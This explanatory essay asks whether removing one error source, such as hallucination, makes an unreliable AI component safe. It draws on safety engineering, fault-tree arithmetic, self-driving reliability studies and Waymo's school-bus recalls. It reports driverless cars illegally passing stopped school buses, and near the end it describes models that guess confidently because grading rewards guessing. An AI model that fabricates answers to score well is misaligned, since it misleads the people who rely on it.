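# Whether removing a known source of error makes an unreliable AI component safe

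## Safe systems and reliable components

Safety engineering keeps the risk of harm from aircraft, chemical plants, medical devices and other dangerous machinery acceptably low. Engineers in this field have always had to build with parts that break, wear out or behave unexpectedly, and AI is a new kind of unreliable part. The best-known weakness of language models is hallucination, in which a model produces a fluent statement that is false or that its sources do not support. Developers work hard to reduce it. Whether a model that never hallucinated would be safe to use depends partly on the difference between "reliable" and "safe", which have separate meanings in engineering.

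### Basic terms

A component is one part of a system, such as a valve, a sensor or a language model. The system is all the parts, the people using them and the setting they act in. For a hospital assistant that answers questions about drug doses, the system includes the model, the records it searches, the nurse who reads the answer and the ward where she works. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two computer scientists who specialise in critical systems, insist on including the surroundings because that is where the harm happens. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), they note that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies airplanes, engines and propellers, but never software on its own.

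*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, is a standard source for three more terms. A fault is a defect, an error is the wrong internal state that the fault causes, and a failure is wrong behaviour visible from outside. The chain repeats at each level, since a component's failure is a fault in the system around it. If the model in the hospital recommends a wrong dose, the model has failed. For the hospital, that answer is a fault, and the wrong dose in the patient's chart is an error. The hospital fails only if somebody administers that dose, which a pharmacist may prevent.

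A hazard is a state of the system and its surroundings that can lead to harm. The textbook chapter *Safety*, written for developers of machine-learning products, gives the example of a delivery robot that is moving too fast and has not recognised the pedestrians around it. This state is a hazard even if the robot hits nobody, because it could lead to a collision.

Reliability is how often a component does what its specification requires. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defines it in her book *Engineering a Safer World* as a probability, over a period of time and under given conditions. The conditions matter. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes have not failed, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance. Safety is acceptably low risk of harm from the whole system in its setting. Engineers commonly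 treat risk as a product:

risk = (how often a harmful event happens) × (how severe it is when it does)

Reliability bears mainly on how often things go wrong. It has no term for severity, and it counts only departures from the specification.

### How reliability and safety come apart

Leveson illustrates the difference between reliability and safety with a pressure tank, and the chapter *Safety* uses the same example with a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank more reliable because it takes more pressure to burst them, but a rupture at that higher pressure is more violent. If thicker walls make a rupture ten times rarer but twenty times as destructive, the risk doubles even though the tank is more reliable. With real figures the risk might fall instead, so assessing it requires knowing both how often the tank ruptures and how much damage a rupture does. A relief valve lets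 gas out when the pressure gets too high, so the tank never reaches the pressure at which a rupture would do great damage, and even thinner, less reliable walls are adequate.

The valve adds risks of its own, because it can stick and any flammable gas it releases must be directed somewhere safe. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise argue that engineers who add fire suppression must also analyse what happens when it fails.

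Something breaks in the tank example, but accidents also happen while every part does its job. *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003) describes one at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had instructions to make the computer leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm if any fault occurred in the plant. The computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil just after catalyst had gone into the reactor, when it had only begun to increase the cooling water. It sounded the alarm and held the water at its low rate. The reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted and the contents went into the atmosphere.

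A more reliable computer would have held the water at the same low rate. Leveson writes that if the engineers had foreseen the sequence, they would simply have changed the design so that the water valve opened before the catalyst valve. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in a similar way. Its legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded, which was normal and expected. The software followed its requirements in treating these signals as touchdown, and it shut off the descent engines too early.

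Whether the specification itself failed in these cases is largely a question of wording. Bloomfield and Rushby count an oversight in design as a fault, so in their terms one can say that it did. Either way, the reactor's computer would have passed a test against its specification.

AI systems can go wrong the same way. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, imagine a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents it as current, the technician accepts it, and the repair is wrong, though no single component seems to have failed. The procedure's text is genuine, so a search for invented content would find nothing.

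A system can also be safe without being reliable. A fail-safe system enters a harmless state when it fails, even if it fails often. Human operators who ignore the prescribed procedure are unreliable by definition, but operators have prevented accidents by doing so when the procedure turned out to be dangerous. By contrast, Leveson notes that following the training instructions contributed to the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

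Measuring the reliability of the whole system, rather than of its components, still doesn't establish that the system is safe. A chemical plant can make its product reliably for years while leaking poison into the neighbourhood. A system that rarely fails may also be unsafe if its few failures are catastrophic, a case that *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) highlights.

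Leveson concludes that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a common accuracy score, applies this idea to AI. It treats benchmark results, robustness and even scores for "safety" or "alignment" as properties of a component, and safety as a property of the system. Reliability still matters, however. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that many of the worst accidents, including Fukushima and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, came from interactions between components. But they focus on component failures in AI because they judge current AI components unreliable enough to cause much of the trouble themselves.

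### Four states and three strategies

Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) presents a simple model of where an engineer can intervene. A system is always in one of four states: OK, error, safe failure or unsafe failure. A fault moves it from OK to error. If nothing corrects the error, the system fails, safely or unsafely depending on the consequences. Engineers can use three strategies to influence these transitions.

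- Fault avoidance keeps the system from leaving the OK state. It covers careful design, rigorous checking and anything else that leaves fewer faults to begin with.
- Fault tolerance brings the system back from error to OK before the error causes a failure. It needs a clear statement of what counts as unsafe, since otherwise nobody can tell that the system is in error.
- Failure management accepts that some errors will get through and steers them towards safe failure. A failed train comes to a halt, and the operator takes it out of service. Bloomfield and Rushby group this with resilience, which is recovery after an unsafe failure: a railway revises its signalling after a crash. Resilience is little help where the harm is irreversible.

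Engineers normally combine the strategies. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), a circular on the design of aircraft systems, advised that a safe design usually needs two or more fail-safe principles.

Removing hallucination is fault avoidance. In the hospital, it removes one way for the system to go from OK to error. Errors can still come from an outdated record or an answer that leaves out an allergy. Removing hallucination also doesn't change what happens after an error. If nobody checks doses and there is no safe state to fall back on, any remaining error can reach the patient. A separate check that blocks doses above a safe maximum, which engineers call a guard, acts after the error has occurred. It would stop an excessive dose whether the model had invented the number or copied it from the wrong chart, but it would not stop a dose that was too low.

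Fault avoidance is the main strategy in conventional software, and it depends on a near-complete understanding of how the software works. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that nobody understands a trained model that well, so fault avoidance cannot be the main strategy for AI. They prefer fault tolerance, with guards or with backups built in a different way.

Some safety engineers give guards a lower priority. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, rank redundancy and protection systems among the least effective and most costly ways to design for safety. They prefer to eliminate the hazard, for example by replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one. Eliminating a hazard differs from removing a source of error because it can make a system safer without making its components more reliable. At the English reactor, the solution was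 to open the valves in a different order, which required new instructions but not a more reliable computer. A hospital could likewise limit its assistant to questions unrelated to doses. The model would hallucinate as often as before, but it would not invent doses.

### How rare a failure has to be

Safety engineers put numbers on "acceptably low". For equipment that acts only when called on, such as an emergency shutdown, they usually measure the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a component fails on a single call. Industrial standards grade safety functions by this probability, and Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, urges AI developers to borrow from this tradition. For equipment that runs continuously, engineers count failures per hour. Bloomfield and Rushby give a rough scale for both measures.

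| Assurance needed | Tolerable failure rate | Where it might apply |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 in 1,000 | Lower grades of existing industrial standards |
| Modest | 1 in 1,000,000 | Lower to middle grades of those standards |
| Strong | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | Fatal accidents in airliners and cars |
| Exceptional | 1 in 1,000,000,000,000 | Existential risks from very advanced AI |

They call these allocations speculative because the right figure depends on how many copies of a system are in use and how much harm each can do. The aircraft figure is the best supported. Regulators require that a catastrophic failure condition, one that would prevent safe flight and landing, not be expected even once in the working life of all airplanes of a type. Together, the airplanes of a modern type make 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, or up to 1.5 billion hours, so the limit is roughly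 one such failure in a billion hours.

The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the same number from a target of less than one accident per 10 million flight hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. It assumes that a large aircraft has about 100 potentially fatal failure conditions and divides the allowance among them. Each condition may therefore occur at most once in a billion hours, a limit 100 times stricter than the one for all the systems together.

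On this scale, a component that is "rarely wrong" can still fail often. Suppose the hospital assistant is wrong once in 1,000 answers and handles ten questions an hour, so it gives a wrong answer every 100 hours on average. If one wrong answer in a hundred is dangerous, it gives a dangerous answer every 10,000 hours, or a little over a year of continuous use. That rate may sound tolerable for one copy, but a hospital group that runs 1,000 copies would get a dangerous answer every ten hours. Few AI systems need to meet the standard of an airliner, but many run in far more copies than any airliner does.

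An average score also hides which errors are dangerous. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as agents that carry out tasks with software tools. They found that accuracy had improved much faster than reliability, which they defined as consistent results across repeated runs, steady performance when conditions change, and confidence that matches actual success. They deliberately kept their measure of harm out of the combined reliability score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would look excellent on average.

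### The question and two approaches to it

Suppose one source of error is completely removed from a system that contains an unreliable component, and nothing else changes. How much this reduces the risk of harm from the whole system is a separate question from whether the remaining risk is low enough for the intended use. If dangerous failures drop from one in 1,000 demands to one in 10,000, the failure rate falls by a factor of ten, but it is still a hundred times too high for a system that needs one in a million. A system that was already close to its target might reach it with a much smaller reduction.

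Engineers disagree about where the rest of a system's safety should come from. Some think developers should make the component itself reliable through careful training, testing and built-in restraints, which Bloomfield and Rushby call the trustworthiness perspective. Others take the dependability perspective, that designers should trust the component as little as possible and surround it with simpler guards whose behaviour they understand. Bloomfield and Rushby favour the second view but describe a spectrum between the two, because a guard sometimes needs AI of its own. For example, a guard meant to stop a self-driving car from hitting other vehicles has to detect them, and the parts that do this are built with machine learning.

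## How much risk goes when one source of error is removed

Removing an error source lowers the risk by the share that source was causing. Safety engineers have standard tools for calculating this share, but using them means assuming that all the sources are known, and nobody has a complete list for a self-driving car or a language model. The benefit of a fix therefore also depends on how many sources remain undiscovered and how often each one causes an error.

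### Fault trees and importance measures

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways an accident can happen. Engineers start at the top with the event they want to prevent, such as a patient receiving a dangerous prescription. They write its possible direct causes below it, then the causes of those causes, and stop at basic events whose probability they can estimate. Gates join the levels. An OR gate means that any one of the lower events is enough to cause the event above it, while an AND gate means that all of them have to happen.

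A hospital's drug assistant causes a dangerous prescription only if it gives a wrong answer and nobody catches it. Engineers call this combination an AND gate, and they multiply the probabilities if the events are independent. If the assistant is wrong once in 100 uses and the pharmacist misses one wrong answer in ten, a wrong answer reaches a patient once in 1,000 uses. The wrong answer can come from an invented dose, an omitted allergy or some other source. Engineers call this an OR gate, and they can add the probabilities if the events are rare.

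A combination of basic events that is just enough to cause the accident is a minimal cut set. "Invented dose, and nobody catches it" is one. The total risk is roughly the sum over all the cut sets, and two measures describe how much a single source matters to it. Fussell–Vesely importance, which takes its name from two reliability engineers, is the source's share of the total. Risk reduction worth is the factor by which the risk would fall if the source disappeared:

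Fussell–Vesely importance = (risk from cut sets that contain the source) ÷ (total risk)

risk reduction worth = (total risk) ÷ (risk that remains without the source)

If nothing else changes when the source disappears, the second follows from the first:

risk reduction worth = 1 ÷ (1 − Fussell–Vesely importance)

A source that causes half the risk has a risk reduction worth of 2, because removing it halves the risk. Removing one source makes a system ten times safer only if that source causes 90% of the risk, and a thousand times safer only if it causes 99.9%. On Bloomfield and Rushby's rough scale, each grade of assurance is a thousand times stricter than the one below it. A single fix can therefore rarely move a system up a grade, because few systems have one source that causes 99.9% of the risk.

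### A medication assistant

Suppose a medication assistant gives 100 dangerous answers in 10,000 uses. It invents a dose in 40 of them, omits an allergy in 30, relies on an outdated record in 20 and misreads the request in 10. The hospital automatically checks every dose against a safe range. This check catches 90% of the invented doses but only 20% of the other errors, since a normal dose can still be wrong for a patient who is allergic to the drug. These figures are made up, but the same calculation works with real ones.

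| Error source | Dangerous answers | Get past the dose check | Share of remaining risk | Risk reduction worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented doses | 40 | 4 | 8% | 1.08 |
| Omitted allergies | 30 | 24 | 46% | 1.86 |
| Stale records | 20 | 16 | 31% | 1.44 |
| Misread requests | 10 | 8 | 15% | 1.18 |
| Total | 100 | 52 | 100% | |

In the hospital, the dose check already stops most of the invented doses, so only 4 of the 52 dangerous answers that get through are hallucinations. Eliminating hallucination would leave 48, and the hospital would gain as much by reducing omitted allergies by a sixth. Hallucination looks like the biggest problem when the model is tested by itself, because eliminating it would cut the dangerous answers from 100 to 60.

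A second check that caught 90% of the errors the first one missed would leave about 5 dangerous answers, with or without a fix for the hallucinations. It reduces risk much more than fixing the hallucinations does because a missed check is part of every cut set, while an invented dose is part of only one. The 90% is a generous assumption, since a second check that examined the same things as the first would mostly catch errors the first had already stopped.

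The value of a measure also depends on which others are in place. Removing hallucination prevents 40 dangerous answers if there is no dose check, but only 4 if there is one. The check stops 48 dangerous answers while the model hallucinates and 12 once it doesn't, so a hospital might decide the check was no longer worth keeping. Without it, 60 dangerous answers would get through, more than the 52 that got through when the model hallucinated but the check was in place.

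These figures count errors without weighting them by harm. If an undetected invented dose did ten times as much harm as any other error, the 4 hallucinations would do as much harm as 40 other errors. Removing hallucination would then cut the remaining risk by 45%.

### Sources that nobody has found yet

An event that is missing from the fault tree has an importance of zero, however much harm it does. Engineers find missing events mainly by running the system and seeing what goes wrong, and then they fix them. How well this works depends on how the risk is spread across the undiscovered sources.

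In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), the Carnegie Mellon engineer Philip Koopman illustrated this with two imaginary self-driving cars. Both meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and both drive a billion test miles. The first is vulnerable to 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles, and the second to 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles.

| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
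|---|---|---|
| Unsafe surprises before testing | 1 per million miles | 1 per million miles |
| Average encounters with each kind in a billion miles | 10 | 0.01 |
| Kinds that turn up at least once | Practically all | About 1% |
| Unsafe surprises after fixing every kind found | Almost none | 1 per 1.01 million miles |

The chance that a given kind turns up at least once during testing is 1 − e^(−λT), where λ is how often it occurs per mile, T is the number of miles and e is about 2.718. For the first car, λT is 10, so the chance of missing any particular kind is about 1 in 22,000. For the second car, λT is 0.01, and the engineers will see about 1,000 of the 100,000 kinds. Even if they fix all of those perfectly, 99% of the risk remains. They would have to drive about 69 billion miles to halve the risk.

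Testing would soon reveal a difference between the two cars, which look equally safe beforehand. If the engineers fixed nothing, each car would meet about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles. The first car would meet the same ones about ten times each, while the second would meet a new one almost every time, with only about five repeats. A developer whose incident reports rarely repeat is probably in the second car's situation, and fixing the cause of the latest incident will do little to lower the overall incident rate.

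A distribution has a heavy tail when individually rare events add up to a large part of the total. Koopman suspects that driving has a heavy tail. In his post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, he warns that this could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety only by driving, failing and fixing. He put a question mark beside the idea in his 2018 slides, and the two cars are a thought experiment, so they can't show which one a real car resembles.

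Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* defines an edge case as anything that appears too rarely in the training data, even if people see it every day. Many edge cases are combinations of ordinary things. A car must stop at a stop sign on a fixed pole and then drive on, even if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole. But if a construction worker is holding the pole, the car must wait until the worker turns the sign round. A system can be trained on plenty of people, poles and stop signs and still not learn the difference. Koopman argues that there are too many such combinations to catch them all, and that developers should ask whether they have caught enough to make the remaining risk acceptable.

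Others in the industry agree about the tail but are more hopeful about dealing with it. Ed Olson, head of the self-driving company May Mobility, told Tech Brew in February 2026 that collecting edge cases one by one doesn't work. But he pointed out that a 16-year-old who has just finished driving lessons can cope with situations she has never seen, because she can reason about them. If a car could do the same, one improvement might handle thousands of kinds of surprises at once, including some that no test had uncovered.

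Olson's point also matters for hallucination, which is one label for many separate mistakes, since a model can invent a dose for one drug and not for another. Correcting these one at a time would run into Koopman's problem, because the inventions nobody had noticed would remain. A method that stopped a model from inventing anything would remove those too, but it would not remove undiscovered omissions or misreadings, which may also have long tails.

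Ordinary software provides some evidence of how risk divides among faults. In 1984 Edward Adams published an analysis of IBM's software service, which could install fixes either before a customer ran into a problem or afterward. He found that most of the benefit of fixing in advance came from a fairly small number of faults that caused frequent problems, and that these were found early in the software's life. Once the code had been in use for some hundreds of months in total, the typical customer did better to leave most newly found faults alone until they caused trouble, partly because fixes sometimes introduced new faults.

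*A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (2016) describes a similar pattern at Siemens, where each fault's failure rate was roughly a constant fraction of the one before it. If that fraction is r, removing the k faults with the highest failure rates leaves r^k of the total rate. Removing ten faults therefore leaves about a thousandth of the total if r is 0.5, but about 90% if r is 0.99. In this model, the earliest fixes always help most, but how much of the failure rate remains after them depends heavily on r.

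### A limit on the remaining risk

The number of faults can be enough to set an upper limit on the remaining risk, even if nobody knows how often each fault causes a failure. Bishop and Bloomfield derived such a limit for software in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*. They argue that a fault that often causes failures will soon be found, and one that hardly ever does adds little risk if it remains, so the main concern is faults that cause failures at rates in between.

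Take a fault that causes failures at a rate λ, and suppose that engineers fix it as soon as it causes one. The chance that it is still there after a period of use T is e^(−λT). Its expected contribution to the failure rate at that time is therefore

λ × e^(−λT)

This is small when λ is very small and also when λ is very large. Its derivative with respect to λ is (1 − λT) × e^(−λT), which is zero when λ = 1/T. The worst possible fault is thus one that causes a failure about once in the time the software has been running so far. Putting λ = 1/T back into the formula gives a maximum contribution of 1/(eT). With N faults at the start, the expected failure rate after time T is at most

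N ÷ (eT)

Bishop and Bloomfield make three assumptions:

- Removing one fault doesn't change how often the others cause failures.
- Each fault's failure rate stays constant, which requires people to keep using the software in the same way.
- Engineers notice every failure and correct the fault behind it immediately.

For Koopman's first car, with 100 kinds of surprise and a billion miles of testing, the ceiling is one unsafe surprise in 27 million miles. The car does far better because its surprises are frequent enough for testing to find nearly all of them. With 100,000 kinds, the ceiling is one in 27,000 miles, which is worse than the car's performance before testing, so the engineers learn nothing from it. The formula is useful only when they have good reason to believe N, the number of kinds of surprise, is small.

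It also shows that halving the guaranteed maximum failure rate takes twice as much use. A program that started with 100 faults would need about 37 billion hours of use to guarantee at most one failure in a billion hours, the figure for catastrophic failures in airliners. All the airplanes of a modern type together fly at most about 1.5 billion hours.

The real failure rate is often lower than the ceiling, because faults usually differ a good deal in how often they cause failures. If their rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale across five powers of ten, the ceiling is about four times the real rate. Bishop and Bloomfield compared their formula with records of real software. In an experiment with 31 known faults and a stable pattern of test inputs, the program mostly ran for longer between failures than the minimum the formula predicted. The one result far below that minimum came from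 a fault that a correction had introduced. The failure rate of telephone-switching equipment was sometimes less than a tenth of the ceiling, but it rose again when engineers installed new switches, probably because these used the software in new ways.

Bishop and Bloomfield argue that the formula still holds under modest violations of its assumptions. If engineers need to see d failures before they can identify a fault, the ceiling rises by a factor of d. If a correction introduces a new fault, usage time for that fault is counted from the correction, which makes little difference after enough further use. When people start using the software in a new way, the failure rate jumps, then falls again as the faults in that area are found.

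### Fixes that change something else

Retraining a model may violate the first assumption much more seriously. A programmer who corrects an ordinary program usually changes a few lines and can often say which functions use them. Retraining adjusts numerical weights that the model uses for many tasks, so it may remove the targeted mistake but make another more frequent, possibly one that nobody has seen yet.

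In the extreme case, each retraining would replace the old faults with a fresh set. T would then count only the use since the latest update, and the ceiling would stop falling. If engineers retrained Koopman's first car every 100 million miles, the ceiling would never get below one surprise in 2.7 million miles, however long the fleet had been on the road. Real updates presumably leave most of a model's behaviour unchanged, so the actual ceiling lies somewhere between this case and the ideal one. To estimate it, the engineers need to know how much previous experience still applies to the updated model, which they can't work out from the total mileage.

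An average score can hide regressions, which are things that worked before a software update and don't work after it. If an update reduces wrong answers from 100 to 80 per 10,000, it may have corrected 20 and introduced none, or corrected 60 and introduced 40 new ones. The second update is more dangerous in a hospital where nurses have learned from experience which answers they can rely on. Developers can rerun every question that the old model answered correctly, but this reveals regressions only on questions they have kept.

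Even a small regression can cancel a large improvement when a guard already covers the source that the update removes. In the medication example, eliminating hallucination prevents 4 dangerous answers. Suppose the retraining also made the model slightly terser, so that it omitted 35 allergies instead of 30. The dose check would catch one of the additional five and let four through, so the total would be back at 52, even though the model would pass every hallucination test.

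### The case for repairing faults in service

Finding and fixing errors can still make a system safer. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, points out that aircraft software performs far better than tests before deployment could show. If testing could show only that each critical system fails dangerously less than once in 10,000 hours, then with 100 such systems per aircraft and 50 million flight hours a year, we would have to allow for up to 500,000 fatal accidents a year. At the time, there were about 40 airliner accidents a year from all causes. Bishop argues that safety calculations should account for two things that testing leaves out: engineers repair software after it fails, and other parts of the system prevent most failures from causing accidents.

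His model starts with a single fault. After each failure there is some probability, p_fix, that engineers diagnose the fault and repair it correctly. If the probability is one half, the fault has a 50% chance of disappearing after the first failure and a 25% chance of disappearing after the second, and so on. On average, it causes 1/p_fix failures before it is gone. If each failure has a probability p_acc of leading to an accident, then N dangerous faults will cause, over the whole life of the fleet, at most

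N × p_acc ÷ p_fix

accidents on average. The failure rate does not appear in this formula. A fault that shows itself often causes its failures early, and a rarer fault causes them later, but the expected number before a successful repair is the same. This holds only if the operator grounds the fleet after each failure until the engineers have attempted a repair.

Bishop applies the model to an imaginary aircraft component that has one dangerous fault and fails once in 10,000 hours. He assumes that only one repair attempt in ten succeeds and that one failure in 1,000 leads to an accident. On average, the fault then causes ten failures and 0.01 accidents, or about a 1% chance of ever causing an accident. If the aircraft keep flying during the three months that each repair takes, the expected number of accidents roughly doubles, to 0.021.

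Bishop calculates an average of 1.3 accidents per billion hours over five years of growing use with repairs, compared with 100 without them. He seems to have counted twice as many flying hours as his own formula for fleet size gives, which would make the figure with repairs about 2.7. Repairs would still cut the accident rate nearly fortyfold, even though nine out of ten fail. Starting reliability also matters little, since in his table a component that fails 100 times as often at the start has only about four times as many accidents in the long run.

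The argument depends on N, the number of dangerous faults, being small. With Bishop's figures for repairs and accidents, the expected number of accidents stays below one only if N is less than 100. With 100,000 faults, it could reach 1,000. Bishop assumes a single fault because aircraft software is thoroughly tested and analyzed before it enters service. He and Koopman therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest. Repair works well on a system with few faults, but Koopman doubts that a system built with machine learning has few.

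Faults in AI systems are also hard to diagnose. Engineers cannot repair a fault until somebody notices that it has caused a failure, and an answer that leaves out an allergy can look normal. If people recognise one such failure in 100 rather than one in ten, the expected number of accidents rises tenfold.

A low average risk over the life of a fleet can hide an unfairly high risk for its first users, who encounter the faults before anyone has repaired them. Bishop acknowledges this and notes that safety standards and regulators did not accept arguments based on such averages. He suggests using these arguments to support a stronger claim, for example that the critical parts of the software contain no dangerous faults.

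His formula also lets developers compare different kinds of improvement. Reducing the number of faults tenfold has the same effect as making ten times as many successful repairs, or making a failure ten times less likely to cause an accident. He suggests that recording more data in flight, which makes diagnosis easier, may cost less than removing more faults before release, and that a backup based on different technology might reduce accidents by several powers of ten.

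### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, provides a real test of these arguments. US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early.

The cause was a regression, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road-safety regulator. The cars had long had a feature to keep them from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles, and it had not caused this problem before. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After the change, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes classified itself as blocking the bus and moved on to get out of its way. Nobody had altered the feature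 itself, so engineers reviewing only the new prediction method would have had to think of its effect on that feature to catch the problem.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October, and the company installed a correction in all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. In December it filed a formal recall covering 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the behaviour and no collisions. It said that the sensors and software for avoiding pedestrians had continued to work. In Bishop's terms, this second layer of protection kept p_acc low.

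The school district in Austin, Texas, had asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo refused because it considered its recent fixes sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Its vehicles kept illegally passing school buses. The district's count was 19 in late November, according to an email from a senior official at the regulator (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). By mid-January it had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*.

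At least one of the later cases had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigators, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January. A Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up children. It then sent a message asking a remote assistant, a human employee who helps the cars in unclear situations, whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus, and nobody crashed.

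On this account, the car moved because a person gave it the wrong answer, not because its software classified it as blocking the bus. A fault tree for "car passes a stopped school bus" would have at least two branches, and the November correction dealt with one of them. The remote assistant was supposed to make the car safer in doubtful cases, but here the car had already stopped, and the assistant's mistake set it moving again.

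In November 2026, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had been adequate. It said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). This is strong evidence that the fix did not eliminate the problem, but it may still have reduced it, because the period after the fix was much longer than the period before, which lasted about two months. If 40 incidents had occurred in the two months before and 60 in the ten months after, the monthly number would have fallen from 20 to 6. The regulator has kept the total confidential, so outsiders cannot do this calculation with the real figures.

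Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. Bot Mutiny quotes the statement in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) but could not verify it, and notes that opening an inquiry is not a finding that the fix failed. A citation also requires someone to see the violation and issue a ticket, and schools are closed for much of the summer. If the statement is right, the case fits Bishop's model well, because Waymo tried several repairs, had failures along the way, and eventually made a large improvement with no reported collision between a car and a child at a bus.

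Koopman is less optimistic about the same events. He uses the school buses as an example of an edge case that retraining may not fix, and cites a report that the Austin district tried to help Waymo train its cars, without success. He suspects, though he calls this speculation, that bad behavior is hard to remove from systems that learn the entire driving task from data, because engineers cannot easily tell which new examples would change it. The January incident involved a human mistake, so a failed fix does not always show that the training failed.

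School buses are also too common to be the kind of surprise that Koopman's second car would meet once in 100 billion miles. Waymo's difficulty with them shows that repairing a known problem can be hard, but it is little evidence of how many unknown problems remain. Waymo's later recalls are better evidence of that. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, on 30 November 2026, that the company had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles for two further problems. Some had entered closed freeway lanes, and some had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. The second problem resembles the one with school buses, because in both cases a car moved off when it should have stayed stopped. If the two have a common cause, Waymo may be able to remove both at once, along with similar problems it has yet to discover. Otherwise, it will have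 to find and fix each one separately.

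## Why language models hallucinate and how far the rate can be cut

Language models learn in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text, becoming what engineers call a base model. In post-training, developers make the base model more useful, partly by rewarding good answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining produces hallucinations for ordinary statistical reasons, and that post-training fails to remove them because developers reward guessing.

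### Writing true statements and recognising them

A base model gives every possible piece of text a probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that if it is bad at telling true statements from false ones, it must also write false ones. They imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones drawn from the training text and half are plausible false ones picked at random. The model's own probabilities serve as the classifier. If E is the number of plausible false statements, a statement passes as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/E. With V as the number of valid statements, the result is

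rate of false statements written ≥ 2 × (rate of misclassification) − V/E − δ

Here δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the gap between how often real text falls above the threshold and how often the model's own text does.

The proof covers two kinds of misclassification. The first is a false statement above the threshold. Each false statement makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but the model writes one above the threshold with a probability of more than 1/E, so that statement adds at least twice as much to the rate of false text as to the misclassification rate. The second is a true statement below the threshold. A well-calibrated model writes text from below the threshold about as often as real text falls there. But it gives each true statement there a probability of at most 1/E, so their total probability is at most V/E, and the rest of the text it writes from below the threshold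 must be false.

A birthday question has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is below 1% even if "I don't know" also counts as valid. A model that misclassifies 10% of the test will therefore get at least 19% of birthdays wrong if δ is small. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its training score by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out a stranger's birthday from other things it has learned. Albert Einstein's appears in many documents, but another person's may appear only in an obituary. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) linked the hallucination rate for such facts to the share that appear exactly once in the training text. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen once in a sample to estimate how likely the next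 item is to be new. If many facts appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all, and a base model asked about those can only guess.

If 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem lowers this bound by δ plus some small corrections, which come to about one percentage point for birthdays and a billion training examples.

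Some false answers have other causes. Models repeat falsehoods from their training text. They also process text in chunks such as "EEP", which makes letters hard to count. When Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons in steps before answering, spells the word out and counts correctly. Better reasoning can fix counting errors, but it can't recover a fact, such as a birthday, that the training text never contained.

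### Grading that rewards guessing

A model could still say "I don't know" when asked for a birthday it hasn't seen, but it often guesses instead. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded this way, and the tenth gave partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

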